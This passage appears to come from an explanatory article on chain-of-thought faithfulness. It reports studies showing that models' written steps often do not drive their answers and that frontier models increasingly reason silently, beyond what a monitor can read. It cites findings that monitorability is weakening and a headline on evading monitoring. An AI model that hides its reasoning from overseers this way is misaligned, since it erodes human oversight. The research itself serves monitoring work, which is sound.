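Voting over six levels averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.8 per cent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But voting used six attempts and ordinary reasoning only one, so a vote over six ordinary attempts would be needed to show how much the levels themselves contributed.

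### Reasoning that is not on the page

Anyone who draws conclusions about a model's thinking from its trace assumes that the written steps produced the answer. The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this assumption needs separate evidence. It cites cases in which models made a mistake in a written step but still reached the right answer, probably by using a calculation they did not write down.

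One way to test whether a model relied on a reasoning step is to delete the step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) ran this test on 16 models and found that in most of them the written steps had little effect on the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed its answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time, but on medical questions only 24 per cent. The test can miss steps that the model needed the first time but can reconstruct when they are missing. Still, if a model gives the same answer without "let me double-check", labelling that sentence Evaluate is weak evidence that the model checked anything.

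Stronger models need fewer written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) describes a test of 14 models on 43 benchmarks in which the models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. For frontier models, this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time is wide, at 167 to 691 days.

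GPT-6 Astra went well beyond this trend in mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, without written working, it could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

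Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* illustrates what this means for step labels with a set of invented puzzles. In one, the model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and reply with a single word, the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30 per cent of them. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's success rate fell to 70 per cent. When Astra also had to identify the Danube from Albert Einstein's birthplace, the rate fell to 20 per cent.

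The puzzle requires several facts, a count and a way to connect them, but the reply contains no steps to label. By *BloomEval*'s definitions, the reply would probably count as a break, although nothing was wrong with the reasoning. The falling success rates also show that silent reasoning has limits. A person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the longest version, so Astra's 40-minute figure for competition mathematics does not apply to every kind of problem.

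These results describe what models can do without writing. Ward and colleagues stress that they did not measure how much reasoning models leave out when free to write. *Capable yet Parsimonious* suggests that models leave out the easy parts. It got closed models to write down intermediate reasoning, and found that GPT-6 Astra handled elementary steps internally and wrote only the crucial ones. The model's traces would therefore contain jumps for the same reason that an expert's do. The trend may well continue, since Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models better at predicting text also reason better without written steps.

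A researcher can reduce the problem by giving a model each question twice, once with written working and once without. If the model succeeds both times, the trace may be little more than an explanation for the reader. If it succeeds only with the working, the working probably contributed to the answer, and labels on its steps are more informative. GPT-6 Astra would probably succeed both times on GSM8K, which supplied 42 per cent of the problems in the profiling study, because most of its school word problems take a person only a few minutes.
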